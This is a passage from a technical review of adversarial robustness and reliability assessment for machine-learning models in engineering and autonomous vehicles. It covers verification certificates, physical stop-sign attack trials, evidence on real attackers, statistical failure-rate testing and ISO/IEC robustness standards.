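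Another solution is to average the noisy predictions. Cohen and colleagues cite a related theorem for models with outputs between 0 and 1. Suppose a model predicts a remaining life of 0 to 200 cycles and its average over the noisy copies is 100. With σ = 0.25, the theorem guarantees that the average stays between 69 and 131 cycles under any perturbation with an L2 size of up to 0.1. A maintenance planner would probably find this range too wide to be useful, and it gets wider as the model's output range increases.

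### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the perturbations within its budget. The robustness proofs for aircraft parts allow at most 16 readings to change, so they would not cover an attack like Mode and Hoque's, which altered every reading. Ordinary Gaussian smoothing gives the same L2 radius in every direction, which is a poor fit for concrete data because the scale and the moisture estimate have different tolerances. The 2022 overview describes versions of smoothing that allow more change in some inputs than in others.

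Most certificates also apply only to the neighbourhood of one input. After proving robustness for each of 500 test records, an operator would still need to run the verifier again to certify a record that arrives next week. Katz and colleagues tried to prove robustness for all inputs at once by comparing two copies of a network, but succeeded only with small networks.

The specification can be wrong too. One ACAS Xu property required that "clear of conflict" never be the worst-rated instruction when the other aircraft is distant and slow. Thirty-five networks violated it, but their behaviour was later judged acceptable because they strongly favour repeating the previous instruction. A wrong requirement is more dangerous when the proof succeeds, because nobody is then prompted to re-examine it. The certified digit classifier described earlier had this problem.

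A robust prediction can still be wrong. A damage detector that labels every record "undamaged" is robust to perturbations of any size. Developers should therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model labels correctly and that have a robustness certificate.

Errors in the verifier are another risk. In the 2026 competition, one tool gave 94 answers that were wrong or lacked a valid counterexample, and even α,β-CROWN gave one. Anyone can check a counterexample by running the network on it, but a false proof is much harder to detect. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 transformer cases, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. ACT's result may be a real advance, but the test could hardly have exposed false proofs because the developers of those cases had removed nearly all the ones with known counterexamples. ACT also gave ten incorrect answers elsewhere. Ladner and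 colleagues want future tools to produce proofs that a separate program can check.

Finally, the verified formula may differ from the software in use. Many proofs assume exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers. Katz and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't fully guarantee their solver's results because of rounding. Ladner and colleagues add that a counterexample very close to a limit may be valid in one software version but not in another. The small network's largest output is 0.1 below the alarm limit, a much larger gap than rounding would normally close, but rounding could invalidate a proof that only just succeeds.

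Larger differences can arise if someone retrains the model, compresses it to fit a cheaper device or changes how the software scales the sensor readings. The engineer should verify the exact model file that will run in the plant, include the scaling step in the proof and repeat the proof after every update.

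## Physical trials and evidence from deployed systems

In the digital attacks described so far, researchers could set a model's inputs directly. An attacker who alters a physical object, for example by putting a sticker on a sign, can change those inputs only through a sensor and the software that processes its data. Researchers have tested how well attacks work under this constraint, mostly with road signs.

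### Between the perturbation and the model

A sensor usually removes changes finer than its resolution, and filtering can remove larger ones. Suppose a search adds 0.1 to one reading, subtracts 0.1 from the next, and so on. Software that averages each reading with its two neighbours shrinks this change to a third of its size but leaves a steady shift of 0.1 unchanged. Averaging repeated measurements likewise reduces random error but not a constant offset.

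Physical causes also change many readings together, whereas a digital search can change each number separately. For example, hanging a weight on the Los Alamos frame could alter all 1,640 numbers in a vibration record, but only in the pattern that the added mass produces.

A digital search can find a new perturbation for every image, while a sticker seen by a camera has to work from many distances and angles. Averaged over those views, one fixed change can do no more harm than the best separate change for each view, if both have the same size limit. Physical attackers can make up for this with larger changes because, as *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) points out, a real adversary does not need to keep a perturbation imperceptible.

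None of these obstacles stops an intruder who can write to the data path after the filter, so the results of the digital experiments apply to that case almost unchanged. Fusion with other sensors still helps, because the intruder has to alter every reading that would reveal the change. *Adversarial Attacks on Time-Series Intrusion Detection for Industrial Control Systems* (2019) used data from a water-treatment testbed and counted how many readings an intruder would also have to falsify to hide each attack on the plant. The number ranged from one to several, and some attempts failed because of sensor noise.

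### Stickers on a stop sign

The best-known physical trial comes from Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*. They searched for a single pattern to fool a classifier across many photographs of a sign, confined it to the sign's surface and accounted for the limited range of colours a printer can reproduce. One version was a full poster, and others were black and white stickers meant to pass for graffiti or abstract art.

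The researchers tested the patterns in two stages. In the stationary tests, they photographed each sign from 15 combinations of distance and angle, between 5 and 40 feet away. In the drive-by tests, they filmed from a car that started about 250 feet away and travelled at up to 20 mph, then classified every tenth frame. An attack counted as a success only if the classifier labelled the altered sign "Speed Limit 45", the label they had chosen, and correctly recognised an unaltered sign under the same conditions.

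| Change to the stop sign | Stationary tests | Drive-by test |
|---|---|---|
| Full poster | 100% | 100% |
| Abstract-art stickers | 100% | 84.8% |
| Graffiti stickers | 66.7% | Not reported |

The graffiti stickers failed in five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and in four of them the classifier still labelled the sign "Stop". A car could therefore still have recognised the sign at close range, though perhaps too late to brake.

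Other conditions of the trial also favored the attacker. Eykholt and colleagues built the classifiers themselves and had full access to their internals. They also cropped every image by hand so that the sign filled it. When they cropped more loosely, the abstract-art stickers produced the chosen label about 70% of the time and a wrong label of any kind about 90% of the time. The trial did not include a detector, which a car's software needs to find the sign in the whole scene before labeling it.

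### The objection from moving cameras

In the same year, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017) that an approaching car captures a sign from so many distances that a detector will be correct in most frames, and a simple majority vote over the frames would then give the right answer. They printed 100 stop signs on A4 paper, along with three perturbed versions of each, and photographed them from two distances. The table gives the share of signs that a standard detector found.

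| Printed sign | At 0.5 m | At 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative method | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, an optimisation method | 34% | 33% |

The perturbations made almost no difference at 1.5 m. Lu and colleagues also fixed larger prints to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely made a mistake, though it classified a perturbed sign as a sports ball in two frames.

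The results from Lu and colleagues are good evidence that perturbations made for one image are fragile, but weaker evidence about physical attacks in general. At 1.5 m the detector missed 72% of the unaltered signs, which left little room for an attack to lower the detection rate further. Greater distance also did not always weaken the attack. Coarser patterns, made with the fast gradient sign method to fool a classifier, lowered the detection rate from 67% to 47% at 0.5 m and from 30% to 7% at 1.5 m. Most importantly, Lu and colleagues did not design their perturbations to survive a change of distance. Eykholt and colleagues designed theirs to do so, and their stickers fooled the classifier in 84.8% of the sampled frames, so a majority vote over the whole approach would also have been wrong.

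*Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (2017) reported that the sticker signs did not fool object detectors, and Eykholt and colleagues extended their method to attack one. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) found that tracking an object over successive frames makes attacks harder but does not prevent them. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) claimed the first physical attack on a commercial sign-recognition system under real driving conditions, but it did not establish whether such attacks work on commercial cars in general.

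### Trials on four commercial cars

In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (2024), presented at a security conference in 2025, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested four car models from 2023 and 2024. They chose three published attacks that hide a sign from the software and had already worked on recognition models other than the ones used to design them. None had public code, so the team rebuilt all three and confirmed that the rebuilt attacks fooled the original research models about as often as reported, or more often.

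The manufacturers keep their software secret, so Wang and colleagues designed the perturbations on two public detectors and hoped they would also work on the cars. Two of the cars recognise stop signs and three recognise speed limits, including one that recognises both. This gave five pairs of car and sign and, with three attacks and two detectors, 30 combinations. They put the signs in an empty rooftop car park, drove towards each one at 5 mph from about 50 metres away, and repeated every test three times.

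The attack never worked in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two. Both successful attacks hid the stop sign from the same car, and one used a version of Eykholt and colleagues' method. The overall success rate was 6.7%, compared with an average of 51.6% when the original researchers tried their attacks on other research models. One of the original papers reported success on a commercial car, but its attack failed on all four cars in this test.

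The two percentages measure different things, since the earlier papers mostly counted individual frames. In the car tests, Wang and colleagues counted an attack as a success only if the display failed to show the sign when the driver needed it. Three of the cars stored the signs they detected. After detecting a sign for one second, they still treated it as present a minute later, and dropped it only once they had driven past its position.

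Memory makes it harder to hide a sign and easier to fake one. Suppose an attack has a probability p of fooling the detector at each of m moments during an approach, independently each time. Then

chance of hiding a real sign = pᵐ,

chance of making a false sign appear = 1 − (1 − p)ᵐ.

With p = 0.5 and m = 5, the attack hides a real sign 3% of the time but makes a false one appear 97% of the time. Wang and colleagues used formulas like these to re-score the three attacks against the research models those attacks were designed for.

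| Attack | Average success per frame | Estimated success against a car that remembers signs |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (from Eykholt and colleagues) | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| SIB | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| FTE | 47.5% | 5.2% |

These estimates are probably somewhat too low, because a pattern that works at one moment is likely to work at the next. This makes hiding a sign easier than the formula predicts.

Memory also can't fully explain why attacks failed on the cars, because the one car without it resisted every attack and the car that the attacks fooled had it. Differences between the secret models and the public detectors may matter more, but Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they could not establish the cause. They rule out map data because no map would show a temporary sign on a rooftop.

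The trial may also understate how well the attacks work. An attack that works half the time would still fail three times in a row in one test out of eight. The cars also approached slowly. At 5 mph, a car takes about 22 seconds to cover 50 metres, but at 25 mph it takes less than five. This gave the cars with memory several times as many chances to see the sign, so the same attacks might work better on a road. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of US cars with sign recognition, but that figure counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested one model from each of four brands.

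A monitoring system that keeps its alarm on until someone inspects the structure works like a car that keeps detected signs in memory. Champneys and colleagues' attack hid the damage in 99.58% of records. If the attack's failures were independent across records, at least one of 100 damaged records would still set off the alarm about a third of the time. However, a single false reading is also enough to cause a false alarm.

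### Structures, plants and sites

A literature search found no physical trials on structural sensors. *Enhancing robustness of data-driven SHM models* comes closest. It used data from a scale bridge, but added the perturbation to the recorded data and did not try to produce it by shaking the bridge or interfering with a sensor.

That search did not cover inspection drones or site cameras, and trials on working industrial plant may exist. The road-sign results are more relevant to cameras than to accelerometers. Cameras used for helmet detection film people at changing distances, much as a car's camera films signs, so a real test would need printed patterns and moving people. The helmet simulation described earlier did not include these. A fixed camera at a gate is easier to attack because its view hardly changes.

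### What real attackers do

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found none caused by adversarial examples. They then obtained data from a security company that uses a deep-learning detector to find phishing websites. In July 2022 the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 pages. Most of these were unlike anything in the training data. A small share of the others used decades-old tricks that still worked.

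They conclude that they cannot yet prove whether real attackers compute gradients. The phishing sample contains only pages that the detector could not classify confidently. If a search had changed a page enough that the detector classified it as harmless with high confidence, the sample would have excluded it.

Attackers have a reason to prefer simple methods because they cost less. In a 2021 contest to evade a phishing detector with as few queries as possible, the winning team needed 320 queries and the third-placed team 608. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. Outside a contest, attackers usually have to get past more than one model. Facebook's spam filter, for example, has several layers that mix learned models with other rules, and Apruzzese and colleagues note that an attacker has to bypass them all.

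More recent publications repeat the conclusion without adding much independent evidence. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) argues that gradient attacks are impractical against network intrusion detectors, but it cites Apruzzese and colleagues for the lack of real cases. The *AI Security Report 2026* (2026), from the security vendor Sophos, describes attackers stealing login credentials connected to companies' AI services, which is consistent with attackers using simpler methods.

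*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 271 people who work with AI in industry about outsiders' access. Outsiders had the access needed for a white-box evasion attack in 4.1% of cases and for a black-box attack in 34.6%. Query limits restrict attacks further. The differential evolution search in the concrete example needed about 3,000 predictions for one test case, and only 17–24% of participants reported that outsiders could make that many.

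These figures concern outsiders, so they are of little use in judging the threat from employees and contractors, which may matter more in a plant. The sample also came largely from Europe and North America and covered many industries besides engineering. Grosse and colleagues note that real threat levels may be higher, because participants could report only the routes they knew about.

### Attacks, demonstrations and ordinary faults

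Lists of "real-world" attacks often include research as well as crimes. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviewed cases mainly from ATLAS, a catalogue kept by the research organisation MITRE, and separated out those in which academics attacked a real product without malice. *Known Attacks and Their Impacts on AI Systems* (2026), from the government institute AISI Japan, also draws on academic papers. An entry in such a list may therefore show that an attack is possible without showing that any criminal has used it.

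The commercial-car trial was a demonstration of this kind, since the researchers meant no harm and reported their results to the manufacturers. The Kansas water case was a confirmed attack, but it did not involve fooling a model. Grosse and colleagues cite earlier reports of evasion in real use, and the phishing pages are examples of it, but neither the reports nor the pages are evidence that attackers computed perturbations.

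Ordinary faults can look much like attacks. Lu and colleagues' detector missed most unaltered signs at 1.5 m. They suggest taking several images in the same setting, because a detector's natural errors vary from one image to the next while adversarial effects persist. This may distinguish an attack from random noise, but not from a dirty lens or a drifting sensor, whose effects also persist. To rule those out, an engineer would have to clean or replace the sensor, or compare it with another one.

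### Why the records are sparse

Computed attacks may be missing from the records because they are rare, or because nobody notices or reports them. In *Beyond stop signs*, Mahmood, Ertan and van Dijk (2026) argue that evasion has been too easy to dismiss as a curiosity because the well-known demonstrations are academic. The survey by Grosse and colleagues could not settle which explanation is right. It asked participants how likely they were to notice an attack, but the answers clustered around the middle of the scale and the researchers judged them unusable.

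A lack of recorded attacks is stronger evidence that none took place when attacks are more likely to be recorded. If ten attacks take place and each has a 50% chance of being recognised and reported, the chance that none appears in the record is about 0.1%. If each has only a 1% chance, that figure rises to about 90%.

The view that computed attacks are rare is fairly well supported for phishing and spam, where attackers are numerous, analysts examine suspicious cases every day, and the evasions they find are simple. The record does not show whether such attacks are rare against damage detectors and plant models. A successful attack on a damage detector raises no alarm. An engineer who later found a crack the detector missed would probably blame the model or a sensor, and could check for tampering only with saved raw readings and an independent measurement to compare them with.

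A saboteur with access to the data path may not need a computed perturbation. Replacing current readings with an old recording of the intact structure would hide damage and require no knowledge of the model. Computed attacks on engineering models could therefore be rare even if other kinds of tampering are not.

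## From test results to failure rates in operation

How often a surrogate model fails in operation depends on which inputs the plant produces and how often it produces them. An attack success rate does not measure this, because the tester searches for failing inputs instead of drawing inputs from ordinary use. For one heat-exchanger surrogate, the attack success rate was 94.5% and the random baseline was 1.0%, but an operator cannot infer from either figure how often the surrogate would fail in a plant.

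### The operational profile

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines an operational profile as a probability distribution over the inputs a program receives in use. Nobody can list every input, so engineers group them into conditions. The probability of failure is then

p = q₁f₁ + q₂f₂ + … + qₙfₙ,

where qᵢ is the share of inputs that come from condition i and fᵢ is the failure rate in that condition. The table applies this to an invented damage detector on a bridge, counting any wrong label as a failure.

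| Condition | Share of readings | Failure rate | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mild weather | 90% | 0.01% | 0.009% |
| Strong wind | 9% | 0.1% | 0.009% |
| Frost | 1% | 5% | 0.050% |
| All readings | 100% | | 0.068% |

The detector fails on about 1 reading in 1,500. Frost accounts for 1% of the readings but nearly three quarters of the failures. On a colder bridge, with frost in 10% of readings and mild weather in 81%, the same detector would fail on 0.52% of readings, nearly eight times as often.

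The shares usually come from a log of past use, which may be too short to estimate the share of a rare condition accurately. If two of the 200 readings in a log are from frost, the best estimate of frost's share is 1%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1% to 3.6%. The overall failure rate could then range from about 0.02% to 0.2%. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) handles short logs by calculating reliability over a range of plausible profiles instead of choosing one.

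Tampering could be a fourth condition, with the attack success rate as its failure rate. If someone altered 1 reading in 10,000 and 95% of the alterations worked, tampering would add 0.0095 percentage points to the total failure rate. But the formula also needs the frequency of tampering. The incident records described earlier give no usable figure, and the frequency could rise if an attacker learns that an attack works and repeats it.

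### Testing without failures

The most direct way to estimate a failure rate is to draw inputs from the operational profile and count the failures. If each trial fails with probability p, independently of the others, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.001 and n = 3,000, this is about 5%. An engineer who sees 3,000 trials without a failure can therefore claim, with 95% confidence, that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. At this confidence level, the number of failure-free trials needed is about 3 divided by the target rate.

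| Target failure rate | Trials without failure, 95% confidence | Trials without failure, 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Below 1 in 100 | 300 | 460 |
| Below 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,600 |
| Below 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 46,000 |
| Below 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 460,000 |

*Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) gives the same multiples for software that runs continuously, with hours in place of trials. Showing a failure rate below 1 per 100,000 hours takes 300,000 hours without failure, or 34 years on one machine. Computing reference answers can take just as long. At 45 to 90 minutes per simulation, one processor would need 26 to 51 years to check 300,000 heat-exchanger predictions against the solver.

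Some aircraft functions have far stricter targets, such as a failure probability of one in a billion over a 10-hour flight. Butler and Finelli calculate in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that, at this rate, testers would expect to wait over a million years for one failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the expected wait would still be 114 years.

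Only trials on damaged structures count towards a damage detector's rate of missed damage. A million readings from an undamaged bridge are evidence only about false alarms. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) gives false positives and false negatives separate probabilities in its model of a vehicle's classifier. Champneys and colleagues' classifier missed no damage in roughly 240 damaged test records, which at best supports a miss rate below about 1.2%, and only if the records were independent and real damage resembles the damage simulated with a bumper in a laboratory frame.

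Independence is hard to achieve with sensor data. Suppose the 3,000 trials are 100 readings a day for 30 days, and each day's readings all succeed or all fail depending on the weather. The test then has only 30 independent trials, which support a failure rate below about 10%, not 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, found that assuming independence can make an assessment extremely optimistic. They recommend including doubts about independence in the calculation.

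Ladkin and Littlewood list other conditions that the trials have to meet:

- **The same inputs.** The distribution of inputs in future use must be identical to the one in the test. Their example is software with a maintenance mode that a particular input switches on. If that input never came up in the test but occurs now and then in service, the software will fail at a rate that the test could not have predicted.
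- **A constant failure rate.** Retraining a model or replacing a sensor can change it.
- **Perfect detection of failures.** A missed crack leaves no trace in the log until someone finds it, so a quiet year of monitoring is not a year without failures.
- **No hidden influences.** One developer assured assessors that a program did not depend on satellite positioning. The assessors switched on a jammer, and the program soon stopped working properly.

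After a developer fixes the fault that caused a failure, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes in the count, and assume that the fix changed nothing, than to start counting again from zero. *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites this result from a 1997 paper by Littlewood and Wright.

### Rare failures can be very close

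A model can fail rarely under random noise and still have a failure very close to a normal input. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, explain this with a flat boundary between correct and wrong predictions. If every input has independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, the distance from the original input to the boundary is

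d = −σ × Φ⁻¹(failure rate),

with Φ⁻¹ as in the smoothing certificates described earlier. A failure rate of 1% again puts the boundary 2.33σ away. Typical noise is much longer than that. With 100 inputs its L2 length is about √100 × σ = 10σ, so the nearest failure is less than a quarter as far away as a typical noisy input.

Both figures can be true because only the component of the noise perpendicular to the boundary can move the input across it. That component has a standard deviation of σ regardless of the number of input variables, whereas an adversarial search puts the whole change in that direction.

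| Failure rate under noise | Distance to a flat boundary |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2.33σ |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3.09σ |
| 1 in 1 million | 4.75σ |
| 1 in 1 billion | 6.00σ |

Reducing the failure rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 1 million only doubles the distance to the nearest failure. For a vibration record with 1,640 numbers, typical noise has a length of about 40σ, so even a detector that fails once in a billion noisy readings would have a failure less than a sixth of that distance away. With only three inputs, typical noise has a length of 1.7σ, and a boundary at 2.33σ is further away than most noisy readings.

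Ford and colleagues tested the formula on image classifiers. They found the noise level at which each image had a 1% failure rate, then used projected gradient descent to look for the nearest error. Most of the distances they found were close to those predicted for a flat boundary. In one example, a network labelled 0.1% of the noisy copies of an image "miniature poodle". The formula predicted that the nearest such error would be at a distance of 0.246, and the search found one at 0.189. The typical noise had a length of about 31. A search for any wrong label found an error at only 0.024, so the formula's estimate for one label was a poor guide to the worst case for that image.

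The formula linking the failure rate under random noise to the distance to the nearest failure is inaccurate when the boundary is not flat. If a model with 100 inputs fails only when the total change is longer than 11.7σ, whatever its direction, its failure rate is 1%, but its nearest failure is five times as far away as the formula predicts from that rate. A tiny pocket of failures has the opposite effect, because it can lie very close to the original input and still be so small that random noise almost never hits it. Ford and colleagues found one exception in their own tests, a digit classifier that adversarial training had made more robust to small perturbations but no better in noise. They attribute this to a boundary that was far from flat.

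A test with independent noise can badly understate the failure rate when errors in operation are correlated. For example, a model that gives 100 inputs equal weight might fail 1% of the time under independent noise. If a temperature change shifts all 100 readings together, with the same standard deviation for each reading, the errors add up instead of partly cancelling, and the failure rate rises to about 41%.

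### Adding robustness tests to the profile

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, combine the operational profile with tests around individual inputs:

1. Divide the input space into cells small enough that all inputs in a cell should have the same label.
2. Estimate from recorded inputs how often use falls in each cell.
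3. Draw random inputs within each cell and count how many the model gets wrong.
4. Multiply each cell's failure rate by its share of use and add up the results.

They tried this on an artificial problem with two inputs, which they divided into 62,500 cells, and on two standard image datasets.

| Data | Error on test data | Average failure rate of cells | Failure rate weighted by use |
|---|---|---|---|
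| Two artificial inputs | 1.80% | 0.30% | 0.49% |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 2.35% | 10.66% | 3.65% |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 8.53% | 23.81% | 23.44% |

Weighting raised the estimate for the two-input problem because the model's errors were concentrated where inputs were most common. On MNIST it cut the estimate by two thirds, so an unweighted robustness score would have been much too pessimistic under the assumed profile.

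The two-input estimate is probably too low. Zhao and colleagues assume that their data represent ordinary use, in which case the test error of 1.80% is a direct estimate of the failure rate. Their method gives only 0.49%, possibly because of how it labels cells that contain no recorded data. It takes the model's majority answer in each of these cells as correct, so a cell counts as perfect even if the model is always wrong there. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption. Their upper confidence limit is also 0.49%, which looks too close to the estimate. If the published variance is correct, their formula gives a limit of about 0.88%.

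The estimates for the images assume that every small change within a cell is equally likely in use. Real cameras and sensors produce some changes far more often than others, so an engineer would also have to measure how often each kind occurs.

The number of cells also grows very quickly with the number of inputs. Dividing each of nine concrete-mix entries into ten would give a billion cells. For the images, Zhao and colleagues used a network to compress the data to 8 or 16 numbers and tested only the most heavily used cells. At 6.74 seconds each, the 23,000 CIFAR-10 cells would take 43 hours to test one after another. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) presents a later version that tests a random sample of small regions instead, so less common regions can be tested too.

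### Ordinary faults in sensor data

Besides noise, a model's inputs can change by accident when a network delivers readings late, out of order or not at all. *A Systematic Approach for Evaluating Artificial Intelligence Models in Industrial Settings* (Benedick, Robert and Le Traon, 2021) simulated these faults on 20 public sensor datasets. It trained seven kinds of model and kept only those with an accuracy above 90%, which left six kinds and 13 datasets.

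The swapping test exchanged 1–20% of the readings in each series with others up to 10 positions earlier. The dropping test deleted readings and filled each gap with the average of its neighbours. Dropping readings did little harm to most models, though one kind, WEASEL, lost 21–41% in accuracy on a dataset of engine signals. Swapping readings did much more harm. The table gives the average accuracy loss in percentage points at the most severe setting, along with the loss on a miniature factory in which a light sensor sorted parts by colour.

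| Model | Public datasets tested | Loss on public datasets | Loss on the model factory |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | 4 | 3 | About 12 |
| MCDCNN | 5 | 3.5 | About 18 |
| CNN | 7 | 5 | About 3 |
| WEASEL | 11 | 16 | Under 1 |
| FCN | 12 | 30 | About 4 |
| ResNet | 13 | 30 | About 1 |

An engineer who used the public results to choose a model for the factory would probably have picked MLP or MCDCNN, the two that did worst there. Part of the reversal may arise because MLP's average covers only four datasets, while ResNet's covers all 13. Benedick and colleagues also tried to predict from a dataset's features, such as its length and number of classes, whether swapping would harm a model. For the five neural networks, the predictions were right only 12–43% of the time, worse than a coin toss. They conclude that engineers have to test each model on its own data.

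These tests measure the effect of each fault but not how often it occurs. If a plant's network log shows that 2% of series arrive with swapped readings, and the model's accuracy on such series is 10 percentage points lower, the fault adds about 0.2 percentage points to the overall error rate. This fault may matter less than a rarer one that makes the model miss damage.

### From a wrong prediction to a hazard

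A false "undamaged" label does not make a bridge collapse. The bridge has to have damage, the other checks have to miss it, and a load has to exceed the remaining strength before anyone makes repairs. Suppose, for an invented bridge:

- a serious crack forms with a probability of 1% a year;
- the detector keeps labelling the cracked bridge "undamaged" 2% of the time;
- routine inspection misses the crack 10% of the time;
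- an unusually heavy load breaks the weakened part before repair 1% of the time.

Multiplying the four gives a chance of 1 in 5 million a year, provided each percentage still holds after the earlier steps have happened.

| Situation | Detector misses the crack | Inspection misses the crack | Chance of a break per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal operation | 2% | 10% | 1 in 5 million |
| Someone hides the damage from the detector | 100% | 10% | 1 in 100,000 |
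| The owner stops inspections | 2% | 100% | 1 in 500,000 |
| Both | 100% | 100% | 1 in 10,000 |

An attack that always works raises the risk fiftyfold, but how serious that is depends heavily on the inspections. The owner may have bought the detector to inspect less often, in which case the model's errors weaken the inspections that would have caught them. An engineer's review may also add little if it relies on the same altered vibration record as the model.

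Dong and colleagues run the calculation in reverse. They start with a system's hazards and use a fault tree (a diagram of the combinations of events that lead to each hazard) to derive a reliability target for the learned model. Their main example is a simulated underwater vehicle that must find pipelines and cables without hitting them. For the invented bridge, with a limit of 1 in 10 million a year, the detector can miss 1% of cracks if inspections continue. The owner could support that figure by testing the detector on 300 representative damaged cases with no misses. Without inspections, the detector can miss only 0.1% of cracks, and the owner would need 3,000 cases.

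A safety margin can absorb a wrong prediction. If a slab needs 24 MPa concrete to stand without props and the specification requires 30 MPa, an overestimate of 2.5 MPa uses less than half of the margin. But the margin also has to cover poor curing, unexpected loads and other errors, so the designer cannot reserve all of it for wrong predictions.

Redundant models help less than multiplying their failure rates suggests. If three models take a majority vote, each is wrong once in 1,000 readings, and they fail independently, the vote is wrong about 3 times in a million. If a tenth of each model's failures come from a cause that all three share, such as a faulty sensor, the vote is wrong at least once in 10,000 readings, over 30 times as often.

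Butler and Finelli warn that a test may not reveal such shared failures. In one of their examples, each version of a program fails once in 10,000 hours, and two versions fail together once in 100,000 hours. A year of testing would probably show no joint failure, and an engineer who assumed independence would then calculate a system failure rate over 300 times too low. They also describe an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs and found far more joint failures than independence would predict. The attacks that carried over between engine models suggest that learned models may fail together even more often when they share training data.

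### Do small-norm tests matter for safety?

Critics argue that small-norm tests, which search within a small distance of each input, target the wrong failures. *Detecting Operational Adversarial Examples for Reliable Deep Learning* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2021) argues that testers who ignore the operational profile may spend their budget on unrealistic or very rare inputs. Fixing those failures would do little to improve reliability in use. Dong and colleagues add that every practical application accepts some risk, so an operator needs to know what proportion of nearby inputs fail, not whether a single one does.

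That argument is strong for accidental errors but weak for tampering, because someone who deliberately searches for a failing input needs only one, however rare that input is in ordinary use. The operational profile is also an estimate of future inputs. An input that was rare in last year's log may become common after a change of supplier or a cold winter.

Small-norm searches can also help with accidental errors, because they may find failures that are too rare for sampling to show. An engineer would need about 3 million noisy trials without failure to support a rate below 1 in 1 million. If the failure boundary is roughly flat, a search that finds the nearest failure at 4.75 standard deviations of the noise suggests the same rate with far fewer predictions. Structural engineers already use this distance to estimate the failure probability of beams and frames, in the first-order reliability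 method. A neural network's boundary may have pockets and curves that make the estimate badly wrong, so the engineer should check it by sampling noise at a level high enough to cause some failures.

Another objection is that passing a small-norm test gives little assurance about larger, everyday changes. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training improved an image classifier's performance in noise and blur but reduced its accuracy on the most severe contrast changes from 85% to 55%. A developer who reported only the small-norm result would have missed that loss. Yet small accidental changes can also do great harm. In the same paper, ordinary file compression reduced a classifier's score on very noisy images from 57% to 10%, though people could hardly see the difference.

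Engineers had a similar dispute about critical software before learned models became common. Bertolino and Strigini describe a "statistical" position, based on failure rates from realistic testing or operation, and a "perfectionist" position, based on convincing evidence that the software has no defects. They point out that the two sides ask for different evidence and even state their requirements differently, so their claims cannot be compared directly. The perfectionist position is hard to hold in full for learned models, since almost all of them fail on some inputs close to normal ones. The statistical position cannot account for tampering unless someone can say how often it will happen.

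Budgets based on measured tolerances, like those for the concrete model, remove part of the disagreement. A failure within such a budget could happen by accident, so it matters to both sides. An engineer can measure how far crews misjudge the sand's moisture over a season, feed those errors through the model and count how often it predicts 30 MPa for concrete that is too weak.

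## What standards and regulators ask for

The main international standards on robustness and the European Union's law on artificial intelligence (AI) let the organisation that builds or uses the model choose the perturbation budget and the pass mark. They differ in legal force and in how much of that choice the organisation must document and justify.

Standards from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them compulsory. In these standards, "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation and "can" a possibility.

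### The ISO/IEC 24029 series

The ISO/IEC series *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* is the most relevant to adversarial tests. It covers only neural networks, so tree models like those in the landslide study are outside its scope. Part 1 (2021) is a technical report that gives background on existing methods.

ISO/IEC's Part 2 (2023), published in August 2023 and still current in August 2026, is a full International Standard on formal methods, which produce the kind of proof described earlier. Developers who use a stability criterion have to define at least the range of inputs, the range of outputs and the property they expect to hold. For a damage detector, the property could be that the label stays "damaged" when every reading is off by up to 0.05 standard deviations. A comparison between two networks is valid only if they perform the same task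 and the criterion has the same domain and objective, so certificates for different budgets are not comparable.

Part 2 recommends stability criteria for networks that make decisions, and describes them as suited to domains where the expected answer is known to be similar throughout. The certified digit classifier described earlier did not meet that condition. One note in the definitions looks like a mistake. It describes a more sensitive network as *less* likely to change its output when an input change is informative, which contradicts the definition of sensitivity just above it.

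Adversarial tests come under Part 3, on statistical methods. ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 (2025) carries a warning that nobody may refer to it as an International Standard. The vote on the draft closed on 28 April 2026, according to ISO/IEC's project record, and in June ISO/IEC still listed it as under development. Its main requirements are:

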